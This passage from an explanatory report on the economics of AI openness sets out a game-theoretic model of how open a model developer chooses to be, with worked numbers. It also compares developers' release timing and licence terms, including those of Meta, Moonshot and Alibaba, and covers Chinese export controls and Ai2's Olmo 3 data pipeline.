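Here c sets the general level of cost, η₁ and η₂ are the incumbent's openness in the two periods, and ηₑ is the entrant's openness. Openness runs from zero to a fixed maximum. If c is 1, an effort of 3 costs 9 when openness is zero and 3.6 when openness is 1.5.

This cost is mostly engineering work. Xu and colleagues cite an application for choosing headlines in which a fine-tuning run took about $3 of computing, but its developers rated the implementation effort as high.

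The second formula includes k, the "data flywheel". By running its application, the deployer learns where the incumbent's model fails, how to test it and which instructions work. This experience makes it cheaper to adapt the same family of models again, and a higher k means that each unit of past use saves more. The base model does not improve. Jamison and Yu, by contrast, use the term for a developer that learns from its customers and builds a better next model.

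The spillover appears in the third formula, where the incumbent's earlier openness, η₁, lowers the cost of adapting the entrant's model. For example, DeepSeek built one of its smaller R1 models on Qwen2.5-32B, and the same fine-tuning software supports both. A deployer that had worked with the Qwen model could keep much of its training and testing set-up when it moved to DeepSeek's.

### When the deployer stays

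D stands for the whole denominator in any of these formulas. The deployer maximises its profit, (θ − w)Q − cQ²/D, by choosing effort D(θ − w)/2c, which gives it a profit of D(θ − w)²/4c. If two developers charge the same fee, the deployer therefore earns more with the model that has the larger D.

In period 2 both developers choose maximum openness, since the game ends there and they have no later competition to worry about. Xu and colleagues fix the entrant's fee at the lower of two possible levels, and consider only cases in which the incumbent must match it to have any chance. The only remaining difference is between 1 + kQ₁ for the incumbent and 1 + η₁ for the entrant. The deployer stays with the incumbent if

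k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

The deployer must save at least as much from what it has learned about the incumbent's model as it saves on the entrant's model from the incumbent's published material.

Openness affects both sides of this condition. It raises effort in period 1, and therefore learning, but it raises the spillover faster over the range of k that Xu and colleagues study. To keep the deployer, the incumbent can therefore open its model only up to a limit. That limit is a/(1 − a), where a = k(θ − w₁)/2c and w₁ is the fee in period 1. A lower fee raises the limit because the deployer uses the model more and learns more without any extra spillover.

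Below that limit, more openness always earns the incumbent more, since it increases use. The same is true above the limit, once the deployer is going to leave anyway. Openness costs the incumbent something only when it changes the deployer's choice. That leaves three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open fully and let the deployer leave in period 2.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee and open only as far as the deployer will still stay.
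- **Dominate:** charge the low fee in period 1 and open up to the higher limit that this fee allows.

"Dominate" refers only to keeping this one deployer, and a firm that follows it need not dominate any market.

### Openness falls and then rises

Xu and colleagues illustrate the game with revenue of 5 per unit of use, a cost level of 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness of 1.5. They did not estimate these numbers from any market.

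Suppose k is 0.20. Under Harvest, the deployer's effort in period 1 is 2.5 × 2.5 / 2 = 3.125. The incumbent collects 2.5 on each unit of use, for a total of 7.81 in period 1, and nothing in period 2.

Under Defend, a is 0.25, so the openness limit is 0.33. Effort in period 1 falls to 1.67, which earns the incumbent only 4.17. But the deployer stays, and its effort of 7.5 in period 2 earns the incumbent another 3.75 at the low fee. The total is 7.92, slightly more than under Harvest.

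The Dominate strategy allows openness of 0.82. The deployer's effort is higher in both periods, at 4.09 and 10.23, but the incumbent collects only 0.5 per unit throughout and ends up with 7.16.

The same calculation for three values of k gives these profits, with openness in period 1 in brackets:

| Strength of learning, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Most profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 (1.50) | 6.79 (0.14) | 5.08 (0.29) | Harvest |
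| 0.20 | 7.81 (1.50) | 7.92 (0.33) | 7.16 (0.82) | Defend |
| 0.25 | 7.81 (1.50) | 8.64 (0.45) | 9.00 (1.29) | Dominate |

At k = 0.10, the incumbent would have to close its model almost completely to keep the deployer, and it would lose more revenue in period 1 than it could earn later. At k = 0.25, each unit of past use creates enough attachment that the incumbent does better by giving up most of its early fee to increase use.

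As k increases, the incumbent switches from Harvest to Defend at k = 0.192, and its openness drops from 1.5 to 0.32. Openness then rises slowly to 0.42 and jumps to 1.14 when the incumbent switches to Dominate at k = 0.237. The analysis stops at k = 0.267. From that point on, a low-fee incumbent could open fully and still keep the deployer.

At k = 0.20, the incumbent gains only about 1% in profit by choosing Defend over Harvest, yet it cuts openness by more than three-quarters. The deployer's profit over the two periods falls from 35.5 to 19.0. A developer can therefore harm its customers a lot by restricting its model, even when it gains very little itself.

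The results also make it hard to infer a developer's motives from its openness. A very open developer may have given up on keeping its customers, or it may be confident that they will stay. The fee helps distinguish the two, since only the confident developer charges little in period 1. Xu and colleagues warn that even a developer with a low fee, useful published tools and loyal customers may not be following Dominate, because a better model or good marketing could produce the same pattern.

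Meta's recent releases resemble the pattern the theory predicts. Meta published the Llama weights through 2025, offered Muse Spark without downloadable weights in April 2026, and then decided to open Muse Spark 1.2. But in the theory, fees drive the developer's choice, and fees were never a large part of Meta's income, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the theory.

### When the entrant has to pay to enter

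In the model so far, the entrant appears in period 2 whatever the incumbent does. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let the entrant decide whether to enter at a fixed cost. This gives the incumbent another reason to restrict openness, because less spillover reduces the entrant's revenue and so could deter it from entering.

With the same numbers, an entrant that wins the deployer from a fully open incumbent earns 7.03. If entry costs 4.5 and the incumbent limits its openness to 0.6, the entrant would earn 4.5, only enough to cover its entry cost, so it has no reason to enter. The incumbent can then charge the high fee in both periods. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Exclude. At k = 0.10, it earns the incumbent 14.38, compared with 7.81 under Harvest.

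If entry costs 7.03 or more, no entrant can profit even against a fully open incumbent, so the incumbent opens fully and remains a monopolist. If entry costs less than 2.81, restricting openness cannot make entry unprofitable, and the three original strategies apply. The incumbent is therefore fully open when it faces no threat of entry, and may also be fully open when it cannot afford to hold off a competitor. It restricts openness when a competitor poses a threat that it can counter.

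Defend and Dominate also keep the entrant out in this version, but they rely on the low fee in period 2. This works only if the incumbent publishes that fee before the entrant decides whether to enter and cannot raise it afterwards. A long contract could commit the incumbent to the low fee, but many API prices can change at short notice. Exclude needs no such commitment, because entry would be unprofitable even if the incumbent charged the high fee.

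### The openness trap

A government might respond by requiring developers to be fully open. In the game, a fully open incumbent cannot keep the deployer, so it has no reason to build attachment by charging a low fee in period 1. It therefore follows Harvest and charges the high fee.

Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the two developers' profits plus the deployer's profit and the benefit to users. With the same numbers as before, the requirement has these effects:

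| k | Strategy without the requirement | Welfare without it | Welfare with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The last row shows what the paper calls an openness trap. The requirement raises the incumbent's openness only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.5, because the model was nearly open already. But in period 1 the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the deployer's effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13. In period 2 the deployer moves to the entrant's model, which is slightly cheaper to adapt, and its effort rises from 13.55 to 14.06. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second.

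Only the entrant benefits, gaining 7.0. The rule is intended to help deployers, the firms that build on foundation models, but the deployer loses the most, at 7.1. Users lose 2.8 and the incumbent loses 1.7.

The trap can occur in this game, but in this example it exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the last 4% of the range studied. The openness requirement has no effect when k is below 0.192 and raises welfare when k is between 0.192 and 0.257. At k = 0.20, it nearly triples welfare. Taken at face value, these results support compulsory openness over a wider range of k than they count against it.

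However, Xu and colleagues leave out a more familiar objection, that developers may spend less on training models they have to give away. Their game holds the quality of both models fixed and does not include research spending, so it cannot show how large this effect would be.

The trap also disappears under fairly small changes to the assumptions. The most important change concerns how much of the deployer's experience still helps after it switches models. In the basic game, none of it does. Xu and colleagues then add a second learning coefficient for the entrant's model. With the same numbers, the trap disappears once this coefficient reaches about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the values of k at which the trap occurs. Once the coefficient reaches 0.018, the incumbent never chooses Dominate, because the deployer has become too hard to keep.

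Some experience surely carries over. A team that has learned to write good tests for a customer-service agent can use many of them on another model, and one fine-tuning framework, LlamaFactory, supports more than 100 language models. But Xu and colleagues cite evidence that switching still has costs. In one line of research, rewording an instruction changed how models ranked against each other, and a survey of 100 chief information officers reported that investment in prompts, safeguards and agent workflows can make it costlier to change models. Still, experience on one model seems very unlikely to be worth less than 2% as much on the next, so the trap in this example probably matters little in practice.

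A weaker spillover has a similar effect. The trap disappears if published material helps with the entrant's model at most two-thirds as much as in the basic game, though the incumbent may still restrict openness. If it helps at most two-ninths as much, the incumbent has no reason to restrict openness.

The requirement's effect on welfare also depends on the deployer's other running costs. In a version with a high fee of 2.25, at k = 0.26, the requirement lowers welfare if the fee is the deployer's only running cost, but raises it if the deployer also spends 0.25 per unit of use, only a twentieth of its revenue, on things like computing.

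The requirement's effect depends on the cost of entry. When that cost is low, the trap gets larger because the requirement brings in an entrant that must pay it. In the middle range, where the incumbent would otherwise follow Exclude, the requirement ends a monopoly and, in this example, raises welfare even after the cost of entry is subtracted.

Xu and colleagues suggest an experiment to measure how much experience with one model carries over to another. Researchers would give similar teams different amounts of practice on one model, assign them new tasks on that model or another, and compare the costs of reaching the same quality. The experiment has not been run, so nobody yet knows where a real deployer would fall in the table.

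The requirement in the game is also much stronger than existing law. For some documents, the EU's AI Act requires disclosure only to authorities or to firms that build on the developer's models, and these documents may do little to help a competitor's customers. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines the separate problem of how a regulator should define openness.

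### Owning the deployer, or subsidising it

The incumbent restricts openness because the deployer might leave. If the two merge and use only the incumbent's model, that reason disappears. Xu and colleagues find that the merged firm opens its model fully because openness still makes adaptation cheaper.

In the running example, the two firms earn more by merging only if k is above about 0.12. Below that, they lose more by giving up the entrant's cheaper-to-adapt model than they gain from removing the fee between them.

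This result does not describe real developers well. OpenAI owns ChatGPT and still keeps its best weights private, probably because publishing them would help other firms' applications compete with ChatGPT. The game has only one deployer, so the merged firm faces no such competition and loses nothing by being open.

Subsidies can reduce openness. Suppose the low fee is 0.8, k is 0.185 and the other numbers stay the same. The incumbent chooses Dominate, with openness of 0.64. If the government then pays the deployer 0.5 per unit of use, the extra use makes the high fee more attractive to the incumbent, which switches to Defend, raises its fee to 2.5 and cuts openness to 0.38. The deployer now pays 2.0 per unit after the subsidy, up from 0.8. This happens only for k between 0.180 and 0.187, so it illustrates a risk of subsidies and is not a forecast.

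### Applications, services and a lead in quality

Two other theories from 2025 give a developer different reasons to open its model. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, starts from the fact that language models are useful in research at many otherwise unrelated firms. The owner of a model has some of the applications it could improve, and other firms have the rest. The owner can open the model so that outsiders help the technology advance faster, or keep it closed and sell them licences now.

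Habibi finds that a firm is most likely to open its model when it has a significant but not excessive share of the compatible applications. A calculation much cruder than Habibi's theory shows how this can happen. Suppose outsiders speed up progress in proportion to their share of the applications, and the owner benefits from that progress in proportion to its own share. Let this benefit be worth 10 × (owner's share) × (outsiders' share), and let licences bring in 2 × (outsiders' share).

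| Owner's share of applications | Gain from faster progress | Licence revenue lost | Net gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.80 | −0.90 |
| 60% | 2.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The small firm would give up licence fees from nearly everyone in return for progress that mostly helps others. The very large firm would lose little revenue but gain little, because few outsiders are left to contribute. If preparing a release and helping competitors also costs a firm 0.5, only the middle firm goes ahead.

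This theory suits large technology companies with many products of their own, but not DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have few applications and under it should prefer to sell licences. Harvest may describe them better. A young company with no strong hold on its customers has little future revenue to protect, so it can open its model and earn what it can now. But Harvest also involves charging a high fee in the meantime, which is difficult when other hosts can offer the same weights.

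Unlike Xu and colleagues, Habibi also allows for a developer whose model is better than its competitors'. This lead makes licences more valuable and so favours keeping the model closed. Jamison and Yu model a related effect, in which a developer loses more from openness as its foundation model approaches the best on the market, but the effect was limited when they fitted their model to data.

The model by Leisten, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, is closer to the argument about complements because it allows income from services such as hosting to justify a release. According to Jamison and Yu, Leisten's paper *Open (?) AI* compares a closed developer, which sells access to its model and the applications built on it, with an open one, which gives the model away and sells the service. Openness pays only if the service is profitable enough and free access leads outsiders to build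 more applications, which increases demand for the service.

Leisten adds the second condition to the simple release condition. The simple condition takes the rise in core sales as given, whereas Leisten attributes it to other firms' decisions to build applications. That makes the argument easier to test, since a release that attracts no builders should not be profitable. The weak point is still that builders can buy hosting elsewhere, so a developer needs some advantage in running its own model, such as lower costs or earlier support for new versions.

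In Xu and colleagues' game, by contrast, the developer earns the same kind of service fee whether its model is open or closed, and openness affects only how much the deployer uses the service and how long it stays. Their theory can therefore explain why a developer that already sells hosting might change how open its model is, but not why a firm would choose hosting over selling exclusive access to its model. Leisten's comparison is more useful for that second question.

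### Openness as a single number

None of these theories explains why a developer would publish its weights and keep its training data secret. Habibi and Leisten compare an open model with a closed one. Xu and colleagues allow for degrees of openness, but they combine access to weights, documentation, tools, stable interfaces and licence terms into a single index. Two models with the same score could be missing quite different parts. Xu and colleagues describe separating weights, training data and tools as a useful next step.

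Their extension on weaker spillovers suggests how this might work. A component is safest to publish if it makes the developer's own model much easier to use but helps little with other models, as with instructions for fine-tuning one particular model. General-purpose training software helps almost as much with a competitor's model, so a developer that wants to keep its customers has less reason to share it. Weights fall somewhere in between, because they are essential for adapting the developer's own model, but a deployer that switches to another model stops using them.

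Training data doesn't fit this scheme, because few deployers need it to adapt a finished model. It is mainly valuable to competing developers, who could use it to build better models. Xu and colleagues exclude this kind of spillover. In their game, the incumbent's openness lowers the deployer's cost of adapting the entrant's model, but the entrant has a model ready either way and spends just as much to develop it. A developer that fears being copied has a further reason for secrecy, especially about the data and training methods that even open-weight developers tend to withhold.

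## Weights: which models are released, when and on what terms

Most large developers have several models at once and usually decide for each one whether to publish it. Google sells access to Gemini and gives away a family of smaller models called Gemma. Meta published the weights of one model on 15 October 2026, three days after it launched a stronger one that it kept closed.

There are three ways a developer can limit the profit it gives up by releasing a model. It can publish only its smaller models, hold a model back until it has something better to sell, or attach a licence that reserves the most profitable uses. Each of these also makes the free model less attractive to the outsiders the developer hopes will adopt it.

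### Small models and large ones

People usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Open-weight models range from less than one billion parameters to nearly three trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

Size largely determines who can run a model. Muse Glimmer, which Meta published in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta cut this to under 20 gigabytes, partly by storing each weight in four bits, so the model runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026). Few people own a machine that can hold it, so most users have to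 go through a company that hosts it.

A developer gives up little revenue by releasing a small model for free, because customers already have free alternatives. Meta tested Glimmer against Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on two dozen benchmarks, and Glimmer did better on half of them. If Meta had charged for Glimmer, it would have been competing with two free models of similar quality.

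OpenAI followed the same pattern with its gpt-oss models, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Two days later it launched its new flagship, GPT-5, and kept its weights closed. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, one of the cheaper models it was selling at the time. Some customers may have stopped paying for o4-mini as a result, but anyone who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it.

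Amazon has also published the weights of a model called Ergo. Like Alibaba, Amazon has a large cloud business that may benefit from free models.

Some developers publish very large models, such as Kimi K3. Alibaba's approach to its largest models has varied. It published the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 under its own licence. IntuitionLabs' *Open Weight AI Model Licenses* reports that this licence has a threshold of 100 million monthly users. Alibaba then sold its 2025 flagship, Qwen3-Max, only through an API. In 2026 it published its largest Qwen 3.8 model but restricted commercial use. Its small models have usually had the least restrictive terms.

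IntuitionLabs found that several developers release a permissively licensed model and a restricted one from the same family on the same day, so a customer can infer little from the company's name about what the licence allows.

### Why a release is permanent

A developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The developer can delete its own download page, but other people keep their copies and can pass them on. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan.

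Permission under the Apache 2.0 licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer that uses it can change the terms only for later models. The developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The owner of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, but people who download weights can keep the old version and can often remove its safeguards easily (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

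A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, so being able to choose when to release it is valuable. Suppose a closed model would earn 8 in its first quarter and 5, 2 and 1 in the next three as competitors catch up. Releasing it would end this income but add 3 per quarter to the developer's other profits.

| When the developer publishes | Profit from the closed model | Added profit after release | Total over four quarters |
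|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| After one quarter | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| After two quarters | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| After three quarters | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Never | 16 | 0 | 16 |

A developer should release a model's weights once the model's quarterly profit falls below what the release would bring in. This happens sooner if a competitor catches up quickly, or if the developer launches a better model and its customers switch to it.

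Uncertainty gives the developer another reason to wait. Suppose that publishing a different model now would bring in 5 this quarter and 9 afterwards, or 14 in total. Keeping it closed would bring in 4 this quarter, then 12 if no rival matches it or 2 if one does, with equal chances. The average total is 11, so publishing now is better than keeping the model closed permanently.

But the developer can also wait a quarter to see whether a rival appears. It then keeps the model closed and earns 12 if none has, or publishes it and earns 9 if one has. Waiting earns 14.5 on average, slightly more than publishing now. If the developer could withdraw a release, it would earn even more, 15.5 on average, by publishing immediately and closing the model again if no rival appeared. In this example, the developer waits only because a release is permanent.

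Waiting also means that a model attracts fewer users once it is released, because people who want a free model will have chosen another in the meantime. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for other tasks, a developer that holds back a leading model for much longer than half a year will release one that is no better than those already available for free.

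According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 exclusively on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights a few days later, in the same month, as it had promised at the launch. The delay prevented other hosts from selling K3 while the model was getting the most attention, but it didn't give Moonshot a chance to reconsider, since the company had already committed to the release.

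### Meta from Llama to Muse

Meta has limited its releases by model size, timing and licence terms. It has changed its release policy more than once while keeping its advertising business, which makes it a good test of the argument that firms openly release what is not core to their business.

| Date | Model | Weights | Stronger Meta model on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama, up to 65 billion parameters | For approved researchers | None |
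| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion | Published under Meta's own licence | None |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | None |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion | Published under Apache 2.0 | Muse Spark |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | None |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | Published under Meta's own licence | Muse Wonder |

The Llama releases of 2023 and 2024 support the argument. Meta released its best models, and from Llama 2 onwards its licence required a separate agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which affected very few firms. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI ecosystem while rivals earned more by selling access to their models. Meta could afford to earn less from its models because it made its money from advertising.

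In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models and announced a third, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, which it did not release. That July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a memo that safety concerns would require Meta to be "rigorous" in choosing what to open. According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he said on an earnings call the same day that Meta's thinking had not particularly changed. But he also gave a commercial reason for caution, saying that some models had become so big that few outsiders could use them, so releasing them might be "primarily helping competitors".

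This reasoning fits the release condition, because a model that few people can run brings in little extra business. But a large open model can be more useful than this reasoning implies, because a hosting company can run it on its own machines and rent access to everyone else.

The remark about competitors is harder to reconcile with the non-core argument. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had written that opening any one model did not give away a massive advantage. If Meta now worried about helping competitors, it must have begun to see the model itself as a source of advantage.

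Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception. However, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

Meta's decision to close Muse Spark is the hardest of its decisions for the non-core argument to explain. If Meta could safely give away Llama because it earned its money from advertising, it could have given away Muse Spark for the same reason. The idea that lagging firms open their models doesn't explain the decision either, because Nolan reports that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

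A better explanation is that Meta wanted to use the model differently. It had spent heavily on its new Superintelligence Labs and was presenting Muse as the basis for a more capable assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. A company that hopes to win users with a better assistant has a reason not to share the underlying model with competitors.

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August. It trained the model on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models, so the release passed on some of their abilities without their weights. Meta's promise on the same day to open its best model, Muse Spark 1.2, was a far bigger concession. Zuckerberg gave political reasons for the return to open releases. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he worried more about the centralisation of AI than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. Nolan suggests that Meta may also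 have wanted to regain momentum, and that a commitment to openness could win it support from users and the government.

By the time Meta kept its promise in October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had announced a more capable series, which the company sells through its API. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented the open version of Muse Spark. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion per token, which makes it faster than its size suggests. All the weights still have to fit in memory, and Meta says two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each can hold them.

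Muse Spark Open is also a separate version of the model, which Meta gave additional safety training before release. The weights behind Meta's API remain closed, according to the software vendor Mixpeek. Users must pass an access gate to download the open version from Hugging Face. The licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which allow many developers, but by implication not all, to use the model for free.

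Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta from the data company Scale AI, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since Meta itself keeps one of its most powerful models, Muse Wonder, secret.

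The October releases fit the non-core argument better than the April one. By then Meta was selling access to Muse Wonder, so it predictably kept that model's weights closed. Releasing Muse Spark Open cost Meta less, because the customers who would pay most could move to the newer model.

But this changes what "core" means. With Llama, Meta treated advertising as its core and every model as outside it. In October 2026, it treated its best model as core and the previous one as something it could give away, although both have the same kinds of components. A model can therefore leave the core just by getting old, and a list of components cannot show when that happens.

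### What the licences reserve

The third control is the licence. DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 have the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds a patent licence and requires people to mark the files they change. Under either licence, a cloud company can host the model and charge for it without paying the developer.

Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. According to Willison, the K3 licence is no longer labelled a modified MIT licence, and its restrictions go much further.

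The licence text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. This definition covers an ordinary API, but not a service that merely passes requests to a model hosted elsewhere, or a finished product that uses the model only inside particular features.

A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or an affiliate runs such a service and their combined revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over any 12 consecutive months. All of the group's revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to K3. Once a company meets these conditions, it needs the agreement before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose, not only for hosting. The rule also covers derivative works, so it applies to fine-tuned versions of K3.

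K3 keeps the display requirement from K2, with the same thresholds. Both rules have two exceptions: purely internal use, and use through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners. Here is how the terms would apply to some invented companies:

| Company | Needs an agreement? | Must display "Kimi K3"? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with $5 billion in annual revenue, whose staff alone use the model | No | No |
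| Model host with $15 million in annual revenue | No | No |
| Model host with $50 million in annual revenue, $1 million of it from K3 | Yes | No |
| Writing app with $30 million in monthly revenue that runs K3 behind one feature | No | Yes |
| The same app, using K3 through a certified partner | No | No |

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Under the licence, K3 is therefore free for most firms that would build on it, but most firms that would compete with Moonshot's hosting must first reach an agreement with Moonshot.

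K3's size makes this restriction more valuable. The model is too large for most customers' machines, so a rule that applies only to hosts covers most of the market. A similar rule for Muse Glimmer would affect only some of its users, because anyone can run that model at home.

These terms make hosting income a better explanation for Moonshot's releases, because Moonshot can now refuse large hosts or ask for a share of their revenue, if courts would enforce the licence. Selling access, more than the weights themselves, then looks like the core of Moonshot's business.

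MiniMax, another Chinese developer, asked users of its M2 model only to display the model's name if they had more than 100 million monthly users or 30 million dollars in annual recurring revenue, according to IntuitionLabs. *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (李, 2026) reports that MiniMax set a threshold for M3 similar to the one for Moonshot's K3. The same article compares these terms with those of the database makers MongoDB and Elasticsearch, which changed their licences after cloud companies began to profit from their free software.

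Restrictions on commercial use can also apply regardless of a firm's revenue or number of users. The French developer Mistral releases some models under a non-production licence, and IntuitionLabs notes that nobody may supply those models commercially without a separate agreement.

DeepSeek and Z.ai also sell access to their models, so the argument about hosting gives reason to expect similar restrictions from them. One possible reason they don't impose them is that customers who fear losing access value an unconditional licence more. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the United States first applied export controls to an AI model, and advertised that any enterprise could download and run it regardless of borders. That promise would have been less convincing if large customers had needed Z.ai's permission.

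### Whether Chinese developers will publish less

Chinese developers make most of the capable open-weight models, so the supply of free models depends heavily on their decisions. Cost is one reason they may release less. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk observed that some Chinese developers had started to keep their latest weights closed, and concluded that they could not afford to keep training expensive models and giving them away. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* repeats this observation but expects a mixture of open and closed models. Moonshot's licence is a milder response to the same pressure, since it lets the company earn money from large hosts while still releasing the weights.

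The Chinese government may also restrict releases. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included a ban on public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. In the same speech, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

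On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft list of export controls with 40 new entries, 23 of them for AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the other 26 (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). It covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

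Under the exception for APIs, selling access to a restricted model from servers in China would not count as an export, but publishing its weights presumably would, because anyone abroad can download them. If the draft becomes law in this form, a developer could keep its foreign income from a restricted model only if the model stayed closed, which rising training costs already favour.

It is less clear how many models the rules would affect. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says they target the leading models. The outright ban looks narrower in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times. For large models, it would cover the core technology of those trained on key sensitive national data, which few commercial models are likely to be.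 Analysts quoted in the same article say companies could still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules, so the effect would depend largely on how readily the ministries grant permission.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights (*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, October 2026). The shift should not yet be treated as settled. Observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but open releases continued, as Webster (2026) pointed out in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

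Beijing also benefits from open-weight releases. Foreign developers improve Chinese models at no cost to China, which partly makes up for the shortage of advanced chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open weights can help Chinese chip makers compete with Nvidia. Stopping all releases would lose these benefits, so the government has more reason to hold back a few of the most capable models than to end the practice.

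Z.ai made the weights of its new GLM-5.3 available for anyone to download while China's full list of AI export controls was still a draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Some exporters have had to register in advance since 16 October, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports, but the full list had not been finalized by the end of that month.

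## Training data and the pretraining recipe

Alibaba, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai published model weights in 2026 without their training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) notes that open-weight developers often reveal very little about their data beyond the number of tokens.

It seems strange for a developer to publish a model's weights but withhold its pretraining corpus. Customers pay for the weights, while hardly any would buy the corpus. If a release cost the developer only the income it could have earned by keeping that component closed, the corpus should be easier to give away than the weights.

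### From web pages to a training set

The most detailed description of a recipe comes from a developer that publishes everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document how Ai2 built the data for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. These were the main sources for pretraining:

| Source | Tokens available after cleaning | Tokens used | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
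| Web pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

The web pages came from Common Crawl, an archive that anyone can download. Ai2 cut the 252.6 billion documents it started with to 38.8 billion by removing spam, adult content, non-English text, and pages that were too short or too long.

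Ai2 next removed repeated text, a step called deduplication. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. Ai2 then removed near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, and long passages that recurred across documents. This left 9.7 billion documents. The final training set used 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty of the documents Ai2 had started with.

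Ai2 chose the proportions by experiment. It sorted the web text into 24 topics and trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture. It then measured each model's performance on a range of tasks, fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and looked for the mixture with the best predicted result. That mixture had much more text about science, mathematics and software than the web does. In a test with larger models, it improved the average score, though performance fell on 13 of 54 tasks.

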